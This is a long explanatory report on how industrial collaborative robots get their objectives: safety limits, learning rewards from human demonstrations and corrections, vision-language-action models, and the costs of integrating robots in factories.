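The tool and the load can also hurt people in ways that a force limit doesn't measure. ISO contrasts a robot that carries a small hot metal bolt with one that carries a large box of paper tissues. A 50 N touch on the hand is within the limit in both cases, but the bolt burns the hand. The standard has separate requirements for tools and calls for a risk assessment of the whole application. Somebody still has to think of each hazard, though, and ISO says that no list can include every significant one because robot applications vary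 so much. ISO (2025) also notes in its catalogue that the standard doesn't cover noise, although noise may be a significant hazard.

Safety limits also have the problem of unforeseen scenarios, but in a milder form, because there are fewer ways to get hurt at one station than things people might want there, and a guard over the hot bolt works without any weights. The calculation of the protective distance also depends on assumptions about what the worker will do. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 seconds, more than the whole protective distance of 1.19 m. The production manager's objection is correct for contact hazards that the assessor has foreseen and measured, because no error in the objective function can make the arm exceed a limit that working safety equipment enforces.

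### When stopping is the hazard

Most limits work by stopping the arm, but stopping can be dangerous when the arm is holding something or pressing on someone. If the robot halts with a 12 kg gearbox above a worker's forearms, the load stays suspended there, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed may drop it. If the arm has pinned a hand against a fixture, stopping keeps the hand there. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling a stop "unconditionally safe" for fixed industrial arms on the grounds that they come to a harmless standstill without power. ISO 10218 has separate subclauses on holding position, on loss of power and on moving the robot without drive power. For a walking humanoid, cutting the power causes a fall, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that in some states even a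 forced upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall.

The right way to stop therefore depends on how far the task has got. In the coolant-tank handover, an arm that is still over the container can halt. An arm that is carrying the tank past the worker may do better to finish the movement and set the tank down on a shelf. When the worker has both hands on the tank, keeping the gripper closed forces the worker to pull against the arm, but opening it may drop the tank if the worker's grip isn't firm yet. The engineer can't choose between these responses by setting a limit on speed or force, and has to work out what people would want at each stage. Writing the objective function involves the same work, but a handover has only a few stages and the answers don't need weights.

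Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that factories define approved exit states for robots that lose permission to continue partway through an action. A team can test these by withdrawing permission at random points and checking whether the robot follows the approved plan. Random timing matters because a team that always stops the arm over a container won't learn what happens when the robot loses permission while two people are holding a tank.

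## Learning the objective from people instead of writing it

The robot still needs an objective within its safety limits. Instead of choosing the weights, an engineer can use software to estimate them from what people do, such as how they guide the arm, which of two motions they prefer, or how they push the arm while it works. With most of these methods, the engineer still has to list the features to be weighted.

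### Demonstrations and choices

In lead-through teaching, the controller replays a path that a worker demonstrated. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same path but works out which weights in the objective would make that path score best. The planner can then use those weights in situations that nobody demonstrated.

In the coolant-tank handover, a worker who guides the arm along the detour instead of the direct route shows that w, the weight on clearance, is above 5. If a trolley lengthens the detour to 7 seconds and the worker now guides the arm along the direct route, w must be below 10.

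People don't always demonstrate what they want, so the software usually treats a demonstration as probable evidence:

P(motion | weights) ∝ exp(β × score of the motion under those weights)

This is the designer model from inverse reward design, except that a motion replaces the written formula. Suppose β is 1, the two routes are the only options, and weights of 6 and 12 are equally likely beforehand. The demonstration without the trolley raises the probability that the weight is 12 to 61%, and the one with the trolley lowers it to 37%.

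More demonstrations narrow the range of possible weights but never determine them completely. Doubling every weight leaves the best route unchanged, and a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration because it makes all routes equally good. Shaheen, West and Zhang explain in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that existing methods therefore need an extra criterion to pick one of the rewards that fit.

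Guiding an arm with seven joints is also awkward, and a clumsy demonstration can look like a preference. Workers can instead choose between two recorded motions, which requires no skill with the arm. The software can use the same formula, with the two recordings as the only options. But each answer provides at most one bit of information, so it takes at least ten choices to single out one of a thousand equally likely sets of weights. An answer provides much less information when most of the candidate sets rank the two motions the same way. The worker also can't feel from a recording how hard the gripper pulls.

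### A push as evidence about the weights

Workers can also correct the robot while it is moving, if its software treats a push as evidence that the weights are wrong and not as a disturbance. The method that Losey and colleagues developed for this works as follows:

1. The planner finds the best trajectory under the current weights. The arm follows it as if attached by a spring, so a person can push it aside.
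2. When someone pushes, the software estimates the whole trajectory that the person would have preferred. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and keeps both ends fixed.
3. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along the planned one.
4. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference.
5. The planner recalculates the rest of the motion with the new weights.

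The fourth step uses this rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

Here α sets how far one push can move the weights. The rule follows from assuming that the bent path is better than the planned one and that the right weights are probably close to the old ones.

Suppose the handover formula gives a weight of −1 to both closeness to the worker's head and the tilt of the tank. The planned path scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.1 for tilt. The worker pushes the arm away, which lowers closeness to 0.5 but also tips the tank, raising tilt to 0.3. With α at 2, the weight on closeness becomes −1.6, as the worker intended. But the weight on tilt becomes −0.6, so the robot will tip the next tank more readily. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the feature that the person most probably meant to change, which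 here is closeness.

They tested the method with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup and started with a wrong objective. Ten people corrected it in three tasks, such as keeping the cup upright or away from a laptop. Compared with an arm that returned to its old path after each push, the learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and it followed the desired motion more closely. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. They did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

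Another study, with 12 people, compared updating every weight with updating one at a time. When two weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced better final weights. When only the weight for height above the table was wrong, updating one at a time kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal but left the height further off, probably because the robot sometimes attributed a push to the wrong feature.

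Both studies made learning easier than it would be in a factory. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired motion, and the formula already contained every feature that needed correcting. The method also treats each push as separate evidence, although a worker may push the arm too far and then partway back. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes learning from the whole sequence of pushes instead.

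Losey and colleagues simplified the mathematics so that it could run in real time. The software keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for each possibility, and the robot never makes a motion just to find out what the person wants. In their simulations, this simplified method performed almost as well as a more complete solution.

Safety equipment may prevent these corrections. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a worker can touch it, so the method needs a station with power and force limiting. The software there must distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental bumps, or an elbow brushing the arm would change the weights.

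### Rules about order

People sometimes want events to happen in a certain order. Suppose a robot must check a screw's torque before closing a cover. Once the cover is closed, the scene looks the same whether or not the robot made the check, so a reward per step can't express this requirement either. A weighted sum also lets the robot make up for a skipped check by saving enough time.

Linear temporal logic, the formal language that Wu, Hu and Lin used for assembly steps, can express such rules directly. It combines simple facts with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "the cover stays open until the check is done". In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) had a robot act on rules that software had inferred from demonstrations. A few demonstrations fit many sets of rules. If every demonstrator places the plates before the cutlery, for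 example, this could be a rule or a coincidence. The software therefore gives each set of rules a probability.

The robot then needs a way to act on several possible rule sets at once. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper from the same group, gives an example with a plate, a bowl and a fork. One rule set, with a probability of 0.3, requires the plate before the bowl. The other, with a probability of 0.7, requires only the bowl. Both forbid the fork. The robot gains a rule set's probability by obeying it and loses the same amount by breaking it:

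| What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|
| Places the plate, then the bowl | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Places only the bowl | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |
| Places the fork | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1 |

The robot places the plate first, even though this is probably unnecessary, because that order satisfies both rule sets. Shah and colleagues call this criterion minimum regret.

Their main test was to set a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order because they were stacked, which leaves 6,720 valid sequences. From 30 demonstrations, the software derived 25 possible rule sets, and the correct one was only the fourth most probable. The researchers compared minimum regret with following the most probable rule set alone. They also compared it with keeping enough of the most probable rule sets to reach a total probability of 90% or 70%. Each version ran 20,000 times in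 simulation.

| Rule sets the robot tried to obey | Runs that broke a rule | Different sequences used |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 (minimum regret) | 3 | 1,962 |
| The 4 most probable (90%) | 5 | 4,253 |
| The 3 most probable (70%) | 13 | 4,882 |
| The most probable one | 10,080 | 10,215 |

*Showing robots how to do your chores*, an MIT news article (Matheson, 2020), reports six mistakes in 20,000 tries, but the paper's table lists three. On a real arm, the minimum-regret version made no mistakes in 20 runs, while the version that used only the most probable rule set made eight. That rule set lacked one of the required orderings.

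The version with three rule sets made only 13 mistakes even though it left out the correct set, presumably because the three together contained the correct set's orderings. Using several rule sets at once therefore protected the robot from choosing the wrong one, but it also made the robot less flexible, since the safest version used the fewest sequences.

Matheson quotes Ankit Shah as hoping that factory workers will teach robots complex assembly tasks this way. Setting the table was a much simpler task. Nobody worked beside the robot, and the researchers supplied the eight facts that the rules could use, which were whether each object was in place. Keeping track of the rules also increased the number of states from 256 to 774,400.

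### Showing the worker what the robot has learned

A worker can correct a wrong weight sooner if the robot shows it. In what Sanneman calls transparent value alignment, this exchange is two-way. The robot infers what the person wants and shows the result, and the person uses it to decide what to teach next. After a few corrections in the handover, a screen could show that one metre of clearance now outweighs 12 seconds of delay, or the arm could demonstrate the route it would take around a trolley.

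These examples match the two kinds of explanation that *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) distinguishes. One kind describes the features and weights. It can give all of them, give a selection, or group them into broader concepts, such as "closeness" instead of separate distances to the head, torso and hands. The other kind shows behaviour, for example the best and worst motions under the learned reward. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the weights to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones.

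They also proposed four ways to test whether a person understands the reward. The person can explain in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several motions, or demonstrate the best motion.

The thesis reports an experiment with people and a statistical analysis of four alignment measures, which found two components of alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's. Policy alignment is how similar the person's choice of behaviour for a given reward is to the robot's. One can be high when the other is low. In the handover without a trolley, a robot with a weight of 6 makes exactly the right motion for a worker who wants a weight of 12. A worker may also know every weight and still be unable to work out which route the arm will take.

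A factory that checks only one component can therefore miss a problem with the other. But Sanneman's further experiments, which varied the number of features, simultaneous tasks and robots, suggest that giving people more complete information about the reward also increases their workload. Explaining the reward through broader concepts was a promising compromise, provided the concepts suited the task and the user. A worker midway through a 60-second cycle has little time to read a list of weights, so a short demonstration between shifts may be more useful.

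### Missing features and mistaken beliefs

Explanations and corrections don't help if the formula lacks the relevant feature. Suppose a worker pushes the arm because it is carrying a bolt with the hot end towards them, but the formula contains only time and closeness. If the push changes only the bolt's angle, both feature totals stay the same, so the weights don't change. If the push also moves the arm back, the robot learns to keep a greater distance from people even when it is carrying something harmless, such as paper tissues.

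Demonstrations have the same limitation. At the invented station, no single closeness weight suited all three scenarios. If a worker demonstrates each scenario once, and β and the weight on time are both 1, the most probable closeness weight is about 1.34. With that weight, the robot behaves well only at the bench. It leaves the part on the table instead of handing it over, and it passes the worker's lowered head. The software attributes the conflict between demonstrations to mistakes by the worker, and more demonstrations in the same proportions won't change the estimate. Bobu and Peng's proposal to have people teach the robot the features themselves addresses this problem, but someone must first notice that a feature is missing.

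People's feedback also depends on what they believe will happen. A worker who thinks the arm needs a metre to stop will push it further away than one who knows it needs 5 cm, even if both want the same level of safety. Software that assumes they both know the real stopping distance will wrongly infer that they want different levels of safety.

Shaheen and colleagues tested this effect in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. They all had the same goal, but the researchers told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route, or placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

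People who read the warning rated the edges as more dangerous, and their feedback favoured routes further from the holes. The part of the change explained by this belief averaged 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). There was no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing choices with corrections probably won't solve the problem.

The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured belief didn't explain, and some participants may have just followed the tone of the text. The participants never saw the elf move, whereas workers see the arm brake every day. But experience may not correct a false belief if a cautious worker always stops the arm before seeing how quickly it brakes. Shaheen and colleagues point to methods that estimate a person's beliefs along with the reward. They cite work by Gong and Zhang in which software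 that ignored false beliefs could infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

### Small errors and large regret

Even with the right features and well-informed workers, a learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead the robot to a bad motion. Suppose software learns to predict workers' scores for handovers from recordings of three motions:

| Motion | Share of recordings | Workers' score | Learned score |
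|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Slow direct route | 39.9% | 6 | 6 |
| Fast swing past the head | 0.1% | −20 | 9 |

The average error is only 0.001 × 29, or about 0.03 points. But the planner picks the motion with the highest learned score, so the arm swings past the worker's head in every cycle. The regret is 8 − (−20) = 28 points. Testing the learned reward on more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the average error would again be about 0.03.

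The average hides the error because the swing is rare in the recordings, while the optimiser looks for high scores however rare they are. In general, if each motion makes up at least a share p of the data:

regret ≤ average error ÷ p

Here p is 0.001, so the average error must be below 0.001 to guarantee a regret below 1. If a possible motion never appears in the data, the average error gives no guarantee.

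An engineer can reduce the danger by letting the planner optimise the learned reward in simulation, asking workers to score the resulting motions, and retraining the reward. In this example, one round would reveal the swing. With a real arm, each round may produce another motion that nobody has scored, so the engineer has to decide when to stop. Keeping the robot's motions close to the recorded ones also helps, but it rules out improvements that nobody has demonstrated.

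### Robots that copy people without a written objective

Imitation learning skips the reward and trains a neural network to copy the demonstrated actions. The best-known recent examples are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and output movements for the arm. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RT-2, a model for images and text that was adapted to robots by treating their actions as pieces of text. It was trained on both material from the web and robot demonstrations.

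Such a model has no written objective for the task. Its training formula measures only how closely the output matches the data. Nobody has to define "gently" or list the features, because the network can learn patterns such as waiting while a worker's head is down. But it can do so only if the data contain enough examples. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) makes the same point about avoidance learned from collision-free demonstrations, which depends on whether the demonstrations represent the hazard.

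Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing the data, and sometimes a written objective is used to produce that data. For *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 19,664 demonstrations by having people specify a few key positions and a motion planner fill in the rest without collisions, after which people screened the results. The planner had a written objective, even though the models trained on the demonstrations did not. Similarly, the 11,100 demonstrations in *HARP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of robots working around active people, come from scripts, and whoever wrote them had to decide what the robot should do when a person interrupts.

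Instructions are a weak way to correct behavior a robot has learned from data. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a simulated arm carry objects higher. Adding the word "high" to the instruction increased the carrying height by only about 2 mm, so they wrote a reward for carrying height and used it to adjust 256 numbers in the model.

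This reward counts height only in proportion to sideways movement, because a robot could otherwise raise the object's average height by holding it still in the air or moving slowly. The researchers also required at least 90% success on the two tasks used for training. With one search method, the arm carried objects 120 to 135 mm higher in these tasks and succeeded 92% of the time, but success on eight other tasks, which the reward didn't cover, fell from 96% to 24%. With another method, scaling the change back to 60% left a 32 mm gain in height and 93% success on the other tasks.

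The model's developers first trained it on demonstrations, then with rewards for completing tasks. Some vision-language-action models have therefore been trained partly on a written objective, even if nobody can find the objective's weights in the finished network.

### Tests of imitation-trained robots near people

Cui and colleagues trained eight vision-language-action models on their dataset and tested them in simulations that included human hands. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure. The table shows success rates for π0.5, which did best overall, and for two other models.

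| Test | π0.5 | VLA-JEPA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact with a person, standard conditions | 84.7% | 81.3% | 4.0% |
| Same, with the person in a different position | 88.7% | 83.3% | 22.0% |
| Same, with reworded instructions | 83.3% | 59.3% | 0.7% |
| Avoid a still hand holding an object | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Avoid a moving hand holding an object | 58.7% | 53.3% | 20.7% |
| Avoid an unfamiliar object and grip | 51.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |

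The wording of an instruction made little difference to π0.5 but a large one to VLA-JEPA. In many failures, the arm stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object, without any collision. In the hardest hand-avoidance test, π0.5 collided in 10% of runs. Training on ten times as many demonstrations had lowered that rate only slightly, from 12.7%.

The planner that generated the demonstrations succeeded in 87% of runs of that test and never collided. The comparison shows that copying safe demonstrations didn't reproduce their safety. It doesn't show that a written objective is better, because the planner had privileged information about the scene that a camera-based model lacks. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully capture unpredictable human behaviour.

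Timing is a separate problem in joint work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, tested two models in collaborative tasks on real robots and found that the robot sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. These models output a short series of actions at a time. If a series in the training data runs from the end of one step into the start of the next, the model can learn to begin the next step without waiting for the person. Longer series made the problem worse. In a study with 16 people on a long assembly task, steering the model's output let it use longer series with less premature help, and the work was faster and had fewer failures than with shorter series.

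The fault arose from how the software divided the demonstrations, so changing the weights could not have corrected it. An engineer also can't use the earlier test to tell a wrong objective from a weak optimiser or a sensor error, because that test needs a written objective to compare motions. They have to look for the cause in the data, the instruction and the network.

Some developers therefore add explicit rules outside the model. In *Tripwire* (2026), an AI agent writes checks that interrupt the learned policy. In a trial on a real robot, one check stopped the arm when a hand reached towards it, and the agent resumed the task once no hand had been visible for 2 seconds. A check takes 0.24 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.38 m in that time, so the checks can't replace a protective distance.

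A factory can also measure the finished motion. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) calculated the energy of the moving gripper on a learning-based robot in production. The energy peaked at 0.295 joules, well below the threshold for a blow to the hand. This kind of calculation doesn't need a written objective, but it can't show whether the robot offers a tool too early.

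## What the difficulty means for factories

Most industrial robots repeat scripted motions on a small range of parts, as Sanneman, Fourie and Shah observe in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020). A factory that uses a robot this way avoids the risk of writing a wrong objective function because it doesn't write one at all. But it has to pay someone to program each motion, and it gives up closer teamwork between robots and people. The difficulty therefore affects factories mainly by limiting what they use robots for.

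### How many robots work with people

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs* reports that more than 64,500 of the robots installed in 2024 were collaborative robots (cobots), which raised their share of new installations to nearly 12%, from 2.8% in 2017. The market-research firm Interact Analysis found that cobot shipments grew another 14.5% in 2025, as Robotics 24/7 reports in *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30* (2026). If IFR's cobot count grew at the same rate, cobots still made up about 12% of installations in 2025.

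These figures count arms sold, so they don't show how many people work beside them. Quality Magazine's *The fine line between industrial and collaborative robots* says that a large percentage of cobots work in places without humans, though it gives no number. IFR said in 2020 that where people and cobots do share a space, its members most often saw them work alongside each other and complete their tasks in sequence.

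Site visits suggest that joint work on one part is rarer still. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed senior staff at nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy: four robot makers, two research institutes and three multinational manufacturers. Most interviews included a tour, and the researchers saw few collaborative stations. At those, the robot slowed down or stopped while a person collected finished parts. An electronics manufacturer used cobot arms almost exclusively, but kept all of them behind Plexiglass because the parts had sharp edges. A small company that makes lightweight arms said that there are few truly collaborative applications, and that even human workers on a production line seldom interact directly.

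Nine organisations are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random or interview line workers. They warn against treating how often a topic came up as a sign of its importance. The interviews are better evidence of why companies make their decisions than of how common each decision is.

### The price of the arm and the price of making it work

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024. If the $16.7 billion is the value of those robots, the average robot costs about $31,000.

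A large robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integrating a robot into a factory costs four to five times as much as the robot itself. Integration means designing the cell, connecting the arm to the other machines, programming it and getting the whole installation to run. For the average robot, that would add $125,000 to $155,000. The ratio comes from a single company, which also sells integration services, so it is only a rough guide.

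Many manufacturers hire a specialist firm, called an integrator, for this work. The interviewees described long start-up periods in which the manufacturer and the integrator repeatedly adjust the line until it runs properly. If the manufacturer later wants a small change, or a component of the cell breaks, the integrator has to come back. Some companies couldn't find enough integrators. The electronics manufacturer decided to do the work itself and made several mistakes at first, but considered the slow start worthwhile. Small firms have less money to spare and can often use robots only for simple tasks.

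Integration is so expensive that when a production line closes, it can be cheaper to throw the robots away than to set them up for another job. A carmaker and a maker of consumer products both said this.

IFR reported in 2026 that easier programming and integration are reducing deployment costs, but did not say by how much. But the carmaker that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed found that some of the new, easy-to-program arms did not yet speed up integration, because they lacked the reliability its lines require.

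### A heavier tank, from the formula to the restart

An objective function adds to this work, for example, when a part changes. Suppose the supplier of the coolant tanks in the handover switches to a heavier tank with a metal bracket on one side. This example and the numbers below are invented.

If the arm replays a taught path, a worker guides it through the motion again, checks that the bracket clears everything, and stores the new path. If a planner chooses the motion, the change of tank can alter which motion scores best, so the engineer may still need to make changes even though the planner can work out a new motion by itself.

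In the original example, the direct route took 3 seconds and passed 0.2 m from the worker's head, the detour took 5 seconds and stayed 0.6 m away, and the planner chose the detour only if w, the weight on clearance, was above 5. Suppose the engineer set w to 5.5. With the heavier tank, the arm moves more slowly and every route takes 20% longer:

| Tank | Score of the direct route | Score of the detour | Planner's choice |
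|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 × 5.5 − 3 = −1.9 | 0.6 × 5.5 − 5 = −1.7 | detour |
| Heavier | 0.2 × 5.5 − 3.6 = −2.5 | 0.6 × 5.5 − 6 = −2.7 | direct route |

The threshold has risen from 5 to 6 because the arm now carries a heavier tank past the worker's head. The formula and the clearance the worker wants haven't changed.

The engineer also has to deal with the camera and the gripper. The consumer-products company in the interviews had a vision system that failed when the parts changed slightly. The company also said that a new object often means redesigning the whole cell around a different gripper. The electronics manufacturer reduces this redesign work by 3D-printing grippers to fit each part, which works because its parts are light.

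The risk assessment comes next. It covers the tank as well as the arm, and a narrow bracket presses harder on the skin than a rounded tank does. Suppose the assessor therefore lowers the permitted speed near the worker, so that the direct route takes 5 seconds instead of 3.6. If the planner takes this limit into account, the direct route now scores −3.9 and the detour still scores −2.7, so the arm goes round the worker again. The safety limit happens to correct the formula here, but in another layout it could slow the detour and make the direct route more attractive. An engineer who checks the formula only before the risk assessment will therefore be using the wrong timings.

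The next step is validation, in which a technician measures the contact force and stopping distance, and the engineer runs the important scenarios with the new tank. The technician has one motion to measure if the robot follows a taught path, but if it uses a planner, the team has to look for the worst motion the planner might produce. The team also has to restart any count of failure-free cycles. At a minute per cycle, it takes 50 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 cycles.

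The factory is then usually under pressure to restart the line early. The consumer-products company described production as so optimised that "every minute that a robot is not moving is money out the window". This pressure favours the taught path, because the factory knows what the arm will do before the line restarts.

### Which costs a better formula would remove

None of the challenges that Sanneman and colleagues list is the writing of an objective function. Most of what the companies complained about would remain even if every robot had a perfect one:

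| Obstacle | What companies reported | Would a correct objective function remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Changes to parts or lighting can make the whole system fail | No |
| Gripping | Parts slip, and flexible objects are hard to handle | No |
| Software connections | Robots use 17 to 20 programming languages, most of them proprietary | No |
| Reliability | A carmaker needs robots to run almost nonstop for at least seven years | No |
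| Certification | The whole application has to be safe, including the tool and the part | Mostly not |
| Line changes | Small adjustments bring the integrator back | Partly |
| Exceptions | Cobots are easy to program for simple tasks but not for unusual situations | Partly |

The reliability requirement alone, seven years of continuous running (about 61,000 hours), excludes many new products. Two robot makers gave a typical minimum target of about 16,000 hours, less than two years, although some of their products last 80,000 hours.

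Some hardware faults look like bad decisions by the robot. A capacitive skin covers a robot arm and senses a person 10 to 20 cm away through changes in an electric field. One robot maker said that such skins have sometimes made an arm detect itself and lock in place. To a worker, the arm would seem stuck for no reason, as if its objective function made it too cautious, but changing the function's weights would not help.

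Certification can depend on the objective function. If a factory argues that people are safe because the planner keeps the robot away from them, the assessor has to examine that function too.

Objective functions may be a bigger problem than this table suggests. Companies that use scripted motions pay to program each motion instead of writing an objective, and the table lists that cost under line changes and exceptions. The interviews also date from 2020 or earlier, and IFR says that advances in AI, machine vision and sensing are now increasing what robots can do. If cameras and grippers stop being the main obstacle, the objective will account for more of the remaining cost.

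### Why factories choose fixed paths and separation

On a simple calculation, the separate robot is already the better investment. The average robot from above costs about $170,000 in total, with integration at 4.5 times the robot's price. If a worker costs $50,000 a year, a robot in a separate cell that does the worker's whole job pays for itself in 3.4 years. A robot that works jointly with the worker and saves 10 seconds of a 60-second cycle frees only a sixth of the worker's time, worth about $8,300 a year, so it takes about 20 years to pay for itself. Even if the arm were free, it would take almost 17.

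The profitability analysis leaves out better posture, higher quality and the floor space that a fence takes up. The companies in the interviews named all of these as reasons to automate, but cost was by far the most common reason. The carmaker said the usual comparison with labour costs doesn't necessarily make sense for collaborative systems, since true collaboration doesn't always reduce those costs. It also said flexibility is hard to include in a profitability analysis because nobody agrees on how to define it. An objective function that lets a robot adapt to people mostly brings benefits that this kind of analysis leaves out.

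Low speed makes the joint station even less attractive. The consumer-products company called collaborative robotics "slow-motion robotics", although it also said that attitudes are changing and that robots can usefully assist workers in some situations. It valued fences for safety and also because they keep people from disrupting the robot's work. The maker of lightweight arms said that a robot's main value is that it can work without waiting for a human.

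Companies also use adaptable robots as if they were ordinary ones. The same maker described a German car company that bought an arm able to control its force, which lets it yield on contact and adjust by touch as it works. The car company programmed it to move from position to position and used the force sensing only to detect people. The maker blamed an outdated mindset, though it had an interest in saying so. The car company may have had a good reason, since a fixed sequence of positions is much easier to assess for safety.

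Researchers have long had robots that anticipate what a person will do next, such as the human-aware planner that Lasota and Shah tested. Sanneman and colleagues suggest three reasons why industry doesn't use them:

- The robot has to track the person, which requires good sensors and worries workers. Companies reported fears that sensor data could reveal workers' mistakes.
- The usual cost analysis doesn't capture the benefit.
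- It may be difficult to assess the risks of a cell in which the robot's motion keeps changing.

An assessor who examines a fixed path knows every position the arm will pass through. If a planner chooses the path instead, the assessor has to predict which motion will score best under the objective function, in scenarios that nobody has listed.

French companies seem to have reached a similar view. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Challenges and issues in collaborative robotics* describes a 2018 study of 21 companies by INRS, the French institute for workplace safety research. The companies had high expectations of working alongside robots, but their fears were slightly greater. They generally understood that they couldn't use collaborative robots without thoroughly analyzing the functions and the risks.

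### Programming the task instead of the robot

The companies wanted to move beyond fixed paths. Four of the nine independently named "programming the task and not the robot" as an important next step. The electronics manufacturer hoped to have simulation software plan the arm's motions instead of programming them explicitly. The consumer-products company wanted to teach robots by demonstration, and the carmaker thought workers might one day show robots what to do.

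A worker can program a robot by arranging ready-made steps in a graphical language, which needs no objective function. But if the worker states only the result and the software works out the motion, the software needs some way to compare motions. The company then saves the cost of programming paths but has to pay for specifying an objective.

Whether writing an objective function saves money over teaching the robot each path depends on how many types of part the robot handles and how often the function fails. In an invented example, teaching a path takes 2 hours for each type of part, while writing and testing an objective function takes 60 hours once, plus half an hour to check each type.

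| Types of part | Taught paths | Objective function, no failures | Objective function, one type in ten needs a 20-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 hours | 62.5 hours | 72.5 hours |
| 40 | 80 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| 100 | 200 hours | 110 hours | 310 hours |

Without failures, the objective function saves time once there are more than 40 types. With repairs included, each type takes an average of 2.5 hours, which is more than the 2 hours needed to teach a path, so the objective function never saves time, however many types there are. A company can therefore lose money on an objective function that works for 90% of its parts.

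This difficulty is a problem for small and medium-sized companies. They often make many products in small numbers, so they would gain the most from a robot that plans its own motion. The consumer-products company expected them to drive the market for cobots. But it said they lack the programming skills of large companies and may have fewer engineers, so they are the least able to find out why the arm took a strange route.

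Workers can supply some of the missing knowledge. One research institute said many of the most impressive robot solutions it had seen came from projects in which factory workers helped set up the robot. It thought small companies were better at involving workers, and that some large ones ended up with workers who feared or disliked their robots. The electronics manufacturer has robotics engineers work next to its production lines and collects ideas from across the company, including from line workers. Engineers there are also more likely to hear that the arm has started passing too close to people.

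Sanneman and colleagues point out that little research has concretely shown that involving workers raises productivity. The argument here for involving them is only that an engineer who never watches the robot with its users has to guess more of the objective.

### What an accident would have to show

Most factory arms have no objective function, so when someone is seriously injured beside a robot, the cause must usually be something else, such as the path, the guard, the sensor, the tool or the procedure for entering the cell.

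Even when a robot arm uses a planner, an investigator needs the written objective and a full recording of the event to work out why the arm moved unexpectedly. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether the objective was wrong, the planner's search failed, or the robot detected a worker's hand incorrectly.

Accident rates based on sales figures can also be misleading, because sales are a poor measure of how much people work near cobots. Suppose a country has 100,000 cobots and records 10 injuries a year, but 70% of the cobots run with nobody nearby. If all the injuries happen at the other 30,000, the rate there is about 33 per 100,000, not 10. A falling overall rate could mean that cobots have become safer, or only that more of them are separated from people by Plexiglass.

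One common misunderstanding in the interviews could lead to injuries. When manufacturers began to market arms as "safe", many buyers thought the arms were safe whatever they were doing. A robot maker and a research institute both said that lightweight arms can still be hazardous.

### Humanoids in factories

Humanoid robots would work in spaces designed for people, so factories will more often have to decide what robots should do near people. There are few humanoids so far. About 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, roughly one for every 85 industrial robots that factories installed, according to IFR figures in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). IFR counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a person and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans, even if it has no legs.

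Many of these robots weren't doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions had bought many of them, as had companies that use them to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were among the main early users, but each piloted only a single-digit or sometimes double-digit number of robots. Bank of America's research arm expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, almost 13 times the 2025 sales, and 1.2 million in 2030.

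The size of a pilot doesn't show whether people may walk up to the robot while it runs. This is harder to allow for a robot that balances on two legs than for an arm bolted to the floor, because the two-legged robot can fall over when it loses power. A humanoid 1.7 m tall could hit someone 1.7 m away as it falls, even if it was standing still. The fixed arm in the earlier example needed a protective distance of only 1.19 m at a speed of 1 m/s.

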